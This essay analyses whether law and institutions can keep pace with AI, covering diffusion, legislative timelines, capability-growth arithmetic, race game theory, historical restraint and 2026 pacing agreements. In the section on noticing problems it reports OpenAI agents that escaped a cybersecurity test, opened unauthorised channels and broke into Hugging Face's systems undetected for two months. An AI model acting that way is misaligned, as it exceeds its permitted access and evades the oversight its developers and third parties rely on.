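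Earlier technologies took far longer than AI to spread between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though newer technologies arrived sooner. AI can spread quickly because it runs on phones and computers that people already own, whereas electricity needed wires to every house.

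Even so, adoption is uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than a tenth did. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites a more recent Microsoft estimate that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people use AI.

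These surveys count anyone who uses AI, including someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Bick and colleagues also asked how long people used it at work, and found that it was only 5.7 percent of all working hours. Access has spread in three years, but by this measure companies have hardly begun to reorganise work around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's electricity example was about factories, which took decades to reorganise, so the fast spread of chatbots doesn't refute them. It does mean that scams, cheating and bad medical advice can reach hundreds of millions of people long before companies reorganise.

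### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It came into force about 40 months later, in August 2024, but most of it did not yet apply. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, started in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would apply them by December 2027, 80 months after the original draft, and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

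ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators wrote them during the negotiations and agreed on a text in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. A parliament already considering a suitable bill can evidently respond to a surprise quite quickly, though developers had until August 2025 to comply with the new rules.

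The United States has no comparable interval to measure, because by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of its main bills on frontier AI. Congress can move fast on a narrow subject. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, was introduced in June 2024 and signed 11 months later, in May 2025. But fake pornographic videos had been circulating since late 2017, more than six years before the bill was introduced.

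### What changes while a law is pending

If a capability measure doubles every d months and a law takes L months, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

METR's rounded figure for the long-run trend is d = 7, which gives a factor of about 50 when L = 40. With d = 4 and the same L, the factor is about 1,000. The table uses the Take It Down Act and the two AI Act intervals as examples.

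| Doubling time | Growth in 11 months | Growth in 40 months | Growth in 80 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 8 | 2,200 | 4.9 million |
| 4 months | 7 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 7 months | 3 | 50 | 2,800 |
| 8 months | 2.6 | 32 | 1,000 |

The largest of these numbers are absurd. Growth of 4.9 million times from Opus 4.5 would mean AI could complete tasks that take one person 13,000 years of full-time work. METR counts something as a single task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, and it is hard to think of one that long. The trend must change or the measure must stop making sense well before AI reaches that point.

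The formula is still useful for comparing policies, because only the ratio of L to d matters. If developers slowed down so that the horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, growth during the 40 months it takes to pass a law would fall from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. Passing the law in 20 months would have the same effect. If every lab instead paused for a year and then resumed at the old speed, there would be 28 months of growth, and the horizon would grow 128-fold. Anthropic's six-week delay, even if every other lab copied it, would lower the final horizon by about a fifth.

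Legislators can also write laws that stay useful as technology changes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold 40 months later with about a fortieth of the computing, which would put the new model far below the threshold. The act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change the number without a new law. The US Radio Act of 1927 avoided the problem by telling regulators to serve the public interest, a standard they could still apply after television arrived. Such broad wording gives regulators more power, but it also makes it harder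 for companies to know what the law requires.

### Why a thousandfold gain is not a thousandfold effect

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas people in real jobs rely on past conversations and knowledge of the project, and often have to please someone whose wishes are vague. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

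Data from inside the labs support this caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI and Google figures on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real research work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace, which would still be too short a delay for a legislature that needs 40 months. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He converted scores on another index into METR's units, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

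Small trials of office work have had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

When AI greatly increases the amount of work done, final output may grow far less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users. A government that measured coding activity would therefore think the software industry had nearly tripled, even though the public had barely noticed a change.

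AI researchers seem to expect a very long gap between capability and full use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of experts. The median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of work until 2116. A 69-year gap is hard to believe, and answers in such surveys can shift by 10 to 15 years with the wording of the question. Still, few people would give those two dates if they expected capability to turn directly into use.

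AI progress usually matters to an institution when it crosses a particular threshold. A bank, for example, needs to know whether a model can imitate a customer's voice well enough to fool its staff. If the length of the programming tasks that models can complete then grows another thousandfold, it makes little difference to the bank. But even a modest gain can cause great trouble if it lets a model break into the bank's computers.

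### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a society can respond once an AI capability exists. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of use. They divide the path to harm into three stages, in which someone uses AI harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. People can intervene at each stage.

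Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and rings her father to ask for money. Police can help people **avoid** such calls by making prosecution likely enough to deter the criminal. A bank can **defend** the father by holding unusual payments for a day, so he has time to ring his daughter. If the money goes anyway, requiring banks to refund victims would **remedy** some of the damage. None of these measures requires stopping companies from building voice models.

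Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle. People work out what a capability could do, compare possible responses, put some of them in place, and start again when something changes. A bank can complete the cycle in weeks because it can change its own payment rules, while a refund law may take years. A single figure for how fast institutions respond would hide such large differences.

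Institutions can't respond to a problem with AI until they notice it, and noticing can be slow even for the company that owns the system. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of one of the company's cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Torreggiani and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the agents had opened unauthorised channels in May. The company noticed only in mid-July, about two months later, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

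Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that is close to Collingridge's, but with AI the evidence also goes out of date. By the time researchers publish a two-year study of what a model can do, few people still use that model.

### The time before a capability spreads

A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models whose makers can restrict them, and later becomes cheap and widespread. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an adaptation buffer. In 2025 she suggested that societies make better use of these buffers, and she thought governments should prepare during them instead of trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

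Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the lag between open-weight models and the best models gives a rough estimate of the buffer. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged about three months for the best open-weight models. The largest open models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI had estimated earlier that year that models small enough to run on a single powerful gaming computer were six to twelve months behind the frontier. The buffer is therefore perhaps three months before a well-funded criminal group can run a model with a given capability, and up to a year before almost anyone else can. These estimates are a year old, but Kapoor and Narayanan still described the lag as a matter of months in 2026.

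The buffer is longer when measured by price. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen fivefold to thirteenfold a year since 2023. At those rates, something that costs $100,000 today would cost $1,000 in 22 to 34 months. Under their more cautious assumption of a fourfold fall each year, it would take 40 months, as long as the AI Act took to come into force. The buffer is thus longest for capabilities that need a lot of computing each time they are used, such as searching an entire operating system for flaws.

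A software company can repair many flaws in three months if a lab tells it about them. A hospital that relies on old equipment can't replace it in that time, and a law that takes 40 months will arrive long after a one-year buffer runs out. Governments that want to use buffers therefore need money, staff and legal powers in place before a capability appears.

If the leading labs slow down and open-weight developers do not, society gains time before each new capability first appears but has a shorter buffer afterwards, because the followers catch up. A buffer also gives no protection from accidents at the leading labs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, belonged to one of those labs.

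### Whether the doubling time is shrinking

The formula assumes that d stays constant. If AI speeds up AI research, d will fall while legislators are still debating, and the table will underestimate the growth.

The main evidence that this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, which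 is probably the more relevant figure for a government because it has to keep up with the whole industry.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario AI 2027, changed its forecasts sharply because of this study. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028.

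Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for saying plainly that their model had been wrong. But forecasts that change this much after one study could change back after another, and Anthropic redacted most of this study's key evidence. The dates from their simpler methods also differ by about a year, from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so they describe what happens if people don't make that choice. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

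A faster pace at one company need not feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when it would. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms and C for the capabilities of AI models. The condition is

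(effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of C on new improvements) × (effect of A on C) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first term covers how earlier discoveries make later ones harder or easier, and in most industries it is well below one because people find the easy ideas first. The second covers the feedback loop that people worry about, in which better algorithms produce better models, which then find better algorithms. If the sum is below one, each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the last and the acceleration fades.

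Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the available data that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain needed to meet the threshold. The difference is large, but they published the estimate in September, before METR's study, and found signs that the effect was growing. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

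Google DeepMind's experience fits the lower estimate. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. A month later the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, though the two may refer to different periods or different kinds of gain.

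The evidence suggests that AI is likely causing some acceleration at Anthropic, but it is uncertain whether the same is true elsewhere, and no one has yet shown that the acceleration sustains itself. A government could reasonably plan for a doubling time of about four months and have a contingency plan ready in case it drops to two. If it did, growth in the time it takes to pass even an 11-month law would be 45-fold instead of sevenfold.

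### Whether institutions can speed up too

AI can also speed up the work of governments. On a small scale, three language models drafted most of RAND's forecasting study while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Officials could use AI to summarise thousands of public comments or compare a bill with existing law. But the finding about software releases probably applies to legislation too. Governments and parties spent much of the AI Act's 40 months bargaining, and faster drafting would not have brought agreement much sooner. Courts must still hear both sides, and elections are still held on fixed dates.

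Companies can misuse the argument that rules are too slow. Torreggiani and colleagues recall that industrialists in the age of steam said rapid innovation made rules obsolete, and that deadly boiler explosions remained common into the early 1900s. The causes of these deaths stayed much the same even as boilers changed.

Institutions can also respond to a technology before it arrives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which society heads for disaster without anyone resisting. People react to what they expect. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden political upheaval before such AI exists. That response would be early, but it might be a bad one. Germany and Britain prepared more calmly for radio, since they already had licensing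 powers when broadcasting began.

For AI, the equivalent would be a law with triggers. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they suggest signs that should make governments revise their plans. One is AI completing several-week software projects without help, which is not far beyond the week-long tasks in METR's November update. Another is AI largely automating more than half of AI research. If legislators agree in advance on what happens when a trigger is met, the relevant L becomes the time needed to establish that it has been met, rather than the time needed to pass a law. METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, and a measure that doubles every four months grows by a little over half in that time.

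Anthropic already has triggers, and people disagree about whether it has reached them. Its policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it would meet if AI were plausibly making progress twice as fast as before. When the company prepared to sell shares, it said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A public law would need a clearer test, and inspectors who could publish their evidence without the company's permission.

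## Whether rivals can hold back a technology that gives them an advantage

A law that requires developers to stop when AI reaches a trigger works only if they comply, and a company or country that stops alone may let a rival take the lead. In Dafoe's account of competition, rivals adopt whatever makes one of them richer or better armed, so restraint should not last long. How far that applies to AI depends on what a developer gains by racing, how dangerous it thinks racing is, and how much it knows about what its rivals are doing.

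### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1, which stands for all the money and power that advanced AI would bring. A disaster would leave both with nothing. If both go slowly, each expects half the prize and the chance of disaster is 5 percent, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer takes 90 percent of the prize, but the chance of disaster rises to p. Racing alone pays if

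0.9 × (1 − p) > 0.475

This holds until p reaches about 47 percent. A developer who cares only about the prize would accept almost an even chance of disaster to get ahead. If a developer racing alone could take only 60 percent of the prize, the threshold would fall to about 21 percent. Reducing the advantage of coming first, for example through a binding promise to share the gains, can therefore do as much to encourage restraint as better evidence of danger.

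Above the threshold neither developer wants to race alone, but both may still end up racing. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 percent with one racer and 60 percent with two, who would split the prize. Each developer then expects:

| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go slowly | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A developer does slightly better by going slowly if the other developer does too. But if the other races, racing is four times as good as going slowly, because a slow developer gets only a tenth of the prize and still faces a 50 percent chance of disaster. So two developers who are racing will keep racing, even though both would more than double their expected gain by slowing down together.

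With these payoffs, a developer should go slowly only if it is at least 86 percent sure that its rival will too, which is why verification matters. If the chances of disaster were 70 percent with one racer and 80 percent with two, it would need to be only 25 percent sure. Inspections and shared evidence of danger can therefore partly replace each other.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the better choice whatever the other player does. That is correct below the threshold. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the game may instead be a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country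 builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to hold back then has good reason to do the same. Stag hunts are easier to solve because nobody has to act against their own interest, but a government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too, which confirms the rival's fears.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) reaches a similar result with different numbers. In its game, building AI costs one unit, a lone builder takes the other player's ten units, and AI built by either player may destroy everything. Building alone is better than not building only if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, but when the rival is also building, it is better up to 90 percent. Between those figures, the game is a stag hunt.

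Grace also modelled developers who divide their effort between speed and safety. In one version, a rival put everything into speed, and half of a developer's safety work also made the rival's AI safer. The developer did best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning, even though unaligned AI had just a 7 percent chance of causing doom. This result depends heavily on how much safety research rivals can use, which gives labs a reason to publish their safety research. Grace doubts that the models are very good and claims only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

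All these games assume that the players agree about the danger. Carlsmith points out that a developer who thinks the risk is imaginary will race whatever others do and won't want an agreement. The games also leave out everyone except the developers. Most people have no claim on the prize but would suffer in a disaster, so they have reason to object to a race even when the risk is well below 47 percent.

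### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, has a less intuitive result about information. In the model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

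If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take more care when skill matters more than cutting corners (a high μ), and less care when there are more rivals or more hostility. If a team knows its own capability, it cuts corners when it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners when the second team is close behind.

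The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions makes up for the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
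| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity helps in every case. Knowing more about capabilities makes things worse than knowing nothing, which seems to conflict with the case for verification. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, and they learn how good their rivals are. An inspector would tell them whether a rival has kept a promise. Ideally, an inspection system should report whether a lab has stayed within a limit and reveal little about how close its models are to other labs' models.

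That would be hard to arrange for AI. Labs advertise their benchmark scores, so the present race is already near the right-hand column. The public also has good reasons to want inspectors' findings published. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams, both of which work in the model without secrecy. The model is very simple, though. It treats the race as a single contest and assumes that every unit of safety gained means a unit of speed lost. But some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions, also improves the product.

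### When earlier societies held back

If these models are roughly right, restraint should be easiest when breaking ranks brings little advantage, when a good substitute exists, and when outsiders can check who is complying. Six well-known cases allow a rough test:

| Technology | Gain from breaking ranks | Substitute | Can outsiders check? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's weapons | Mostly | Nine states have them |
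| Biological weapons | Moderate for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small | Other chemicals | Yes, by sampling the air | Almost complete phase-out |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment | Hardly | No confirmed case |
| Strong encryption | Large | None | No | American export limits collapsed |
| British textile machinery | Large | None | Poorly | The machines spread abroad |

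Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging of the high-stakes cases. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a secret programme because making bomb material requires large, unusual plants.

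Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as a technology without a substitute, but many countries that went without them had an American promise of protection. India, Pakistan and Israel had no such promise, and all three built the bomb. The two superpowers, which had the most to gain from an advantage over each other, held back least, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. This fits Dafoe's view that the pressure on a country depends on how close and dangerous its rivals are.

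The ban on biological weapons shows how a country can cheat when nobody can check compliance. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Former participants said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, the same belief that keeps both sides racing in the two-developer game.

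All three conditions favoured a phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Manufacturers could make replacements, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join. They have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air, which isn't possible with AI training runs. When some factories began making one of the chemicals again in the 2010s, scientists noticed the emissions in air samples and traced much of them to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

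Human cloning shows that countries can hold back without inspections if cheating gains them little. Grace lists it among valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, and notes that very different countries reached similar rules without negotiating them. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

The last two cases are attempts to hold back other countries. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from 1774 to 1843 and for much of that time also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the machines as an apprentice, sailed to the United States in 1789 and was spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In the 1990s the American government let companies export only weak encryption. A programmer had released a strong encryption program in 1991, it spread abroad over the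 internet, and the government gave up most of the controls in 2000. The policy also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export version, which attackers could break.

These failures fit an observation in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded. The essay argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it from spreading, because inventing requires skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit in one place, while copying requires far less.

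### How far the history applies to AI

Six famous cases are a poor sample. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember weapons that were built more easily than those that never got past planning. Examples in *Paths Untaken* include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a planned bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

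Some of these were bad ideas, though. A government that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because it is costly and might crash had little incentive to build it. Maas accepts that it is often hard to tell why a project ended, but finds a few cases in which treaties, public pressure or worries about risk seem to have been decisive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* counts only cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The group has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. All three had large potential benefits, but none would have let one country dominate another, so they are weak evidence about a race for military or economic power.

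Grace argues more broadly that economic incentives can be weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. This is good evidence that people don't always exploit a valuable discovery at once. It is less relevant to AI, which already has the attention of the world's largest companies.

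In 2022 Maas listed features that had helped countries give up a technology on their own, and thought AI mostly lacked them. A project is easier to cancel if it takes many years to bring in money, if one institution controls it, or if the public dislikes it. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies are building it. Public opinion has changed since then, and most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

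Developing an AI model resembles building nuclear weapons in that training the largest models takes enormous data centers and chips from a specialized supply chain. Carlsmith considers this a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain development. Once a developer has released a model's weights, AI is more like encryption, because people can copy the weights as easily as an encryption program. Work on better algorithms is also hard to detect, since researchers can do it with ordinary computers and small experiments. Agreements are therefore likely to work best if they limit the largest training runs, and to become less reliable as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

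### What the 2026 agreements require

In the summer of 2026 the labs began to ask for restraint openly, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. By December, companies and governments had produced several agreements and proposals:

| When | Measure | What it commits anyone to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from lab employees | Nothing |
| September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies | Internal controls and outside audits, with no legal penalty |
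| September | Steps towards a US–China hotline | Reporting of incidents |
| November | Paris Call, six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |
| November | Anthropic's training delay | One company, for at least six weeks |
| Pending | Three main proposals in Congress | Nothing until one becomes law |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories weren't asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down and a third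 party to support it. The letter is most useful in a stag hunt, where a developer needs to know that its rivals would also prefer to go slowly. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the agreement went beyond a few dissenting employees.

Amodei called for pacing on 12 September. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had already publicly opposed the idea. Agreeing in public is easy, and none of the executives who agreed gave a date for slowing down.

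The White House accord followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. None of these limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies are taking responsibility for safety.

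The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord because it could give companies a way to check on each other. But a company would choose its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring one.

More countries signed the Paris Call, but it is even less detailed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. The two leading countries, the United States and China, did not, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers.

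Contacts between the United States and China have produced little that would slow AI development. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps towards a hotline through which the two governments could report AI incidents. A hotline would help in an emergency, when one government might mistake the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it wouldn't let either government check how fast the other is developing AI.

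Only legislation could bind every American lab. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

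The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the two-developer game within one country, because no lab would have to trust another. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Lotz reports that by the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also wrote that obeying such a law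 shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

### What one company's delay can achieve

Companies have sometimes held back on their own. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the public release of its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei thought the delay hurt Anthropic commercially but set the company's culture.

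After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Two close rivals held back at about the same time without a treaty or a law, which is mild evidence for the stag hunt. However, the pauses were short, and each company was reacting to accidents with its own models.

Anthropic's November delay was different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said the company was postponing pretraining its next model to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very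 substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it does much less to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a postponement several times longer would amount to days or weeks. The six weeks may do more good by giving time for security work than by slowing the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

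Waiting periods seem more effective. Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days. The wait applies again to every new frontier model, so its effects accumulate:

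| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
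| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days to superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock (2026) give the second set of estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

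These delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. A 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would total 84 days. But a trial by one company can show whether the rule works at all, for instance whether staff find ways round it. Legislators would need to know that before they imposed a longer wait on everyone.

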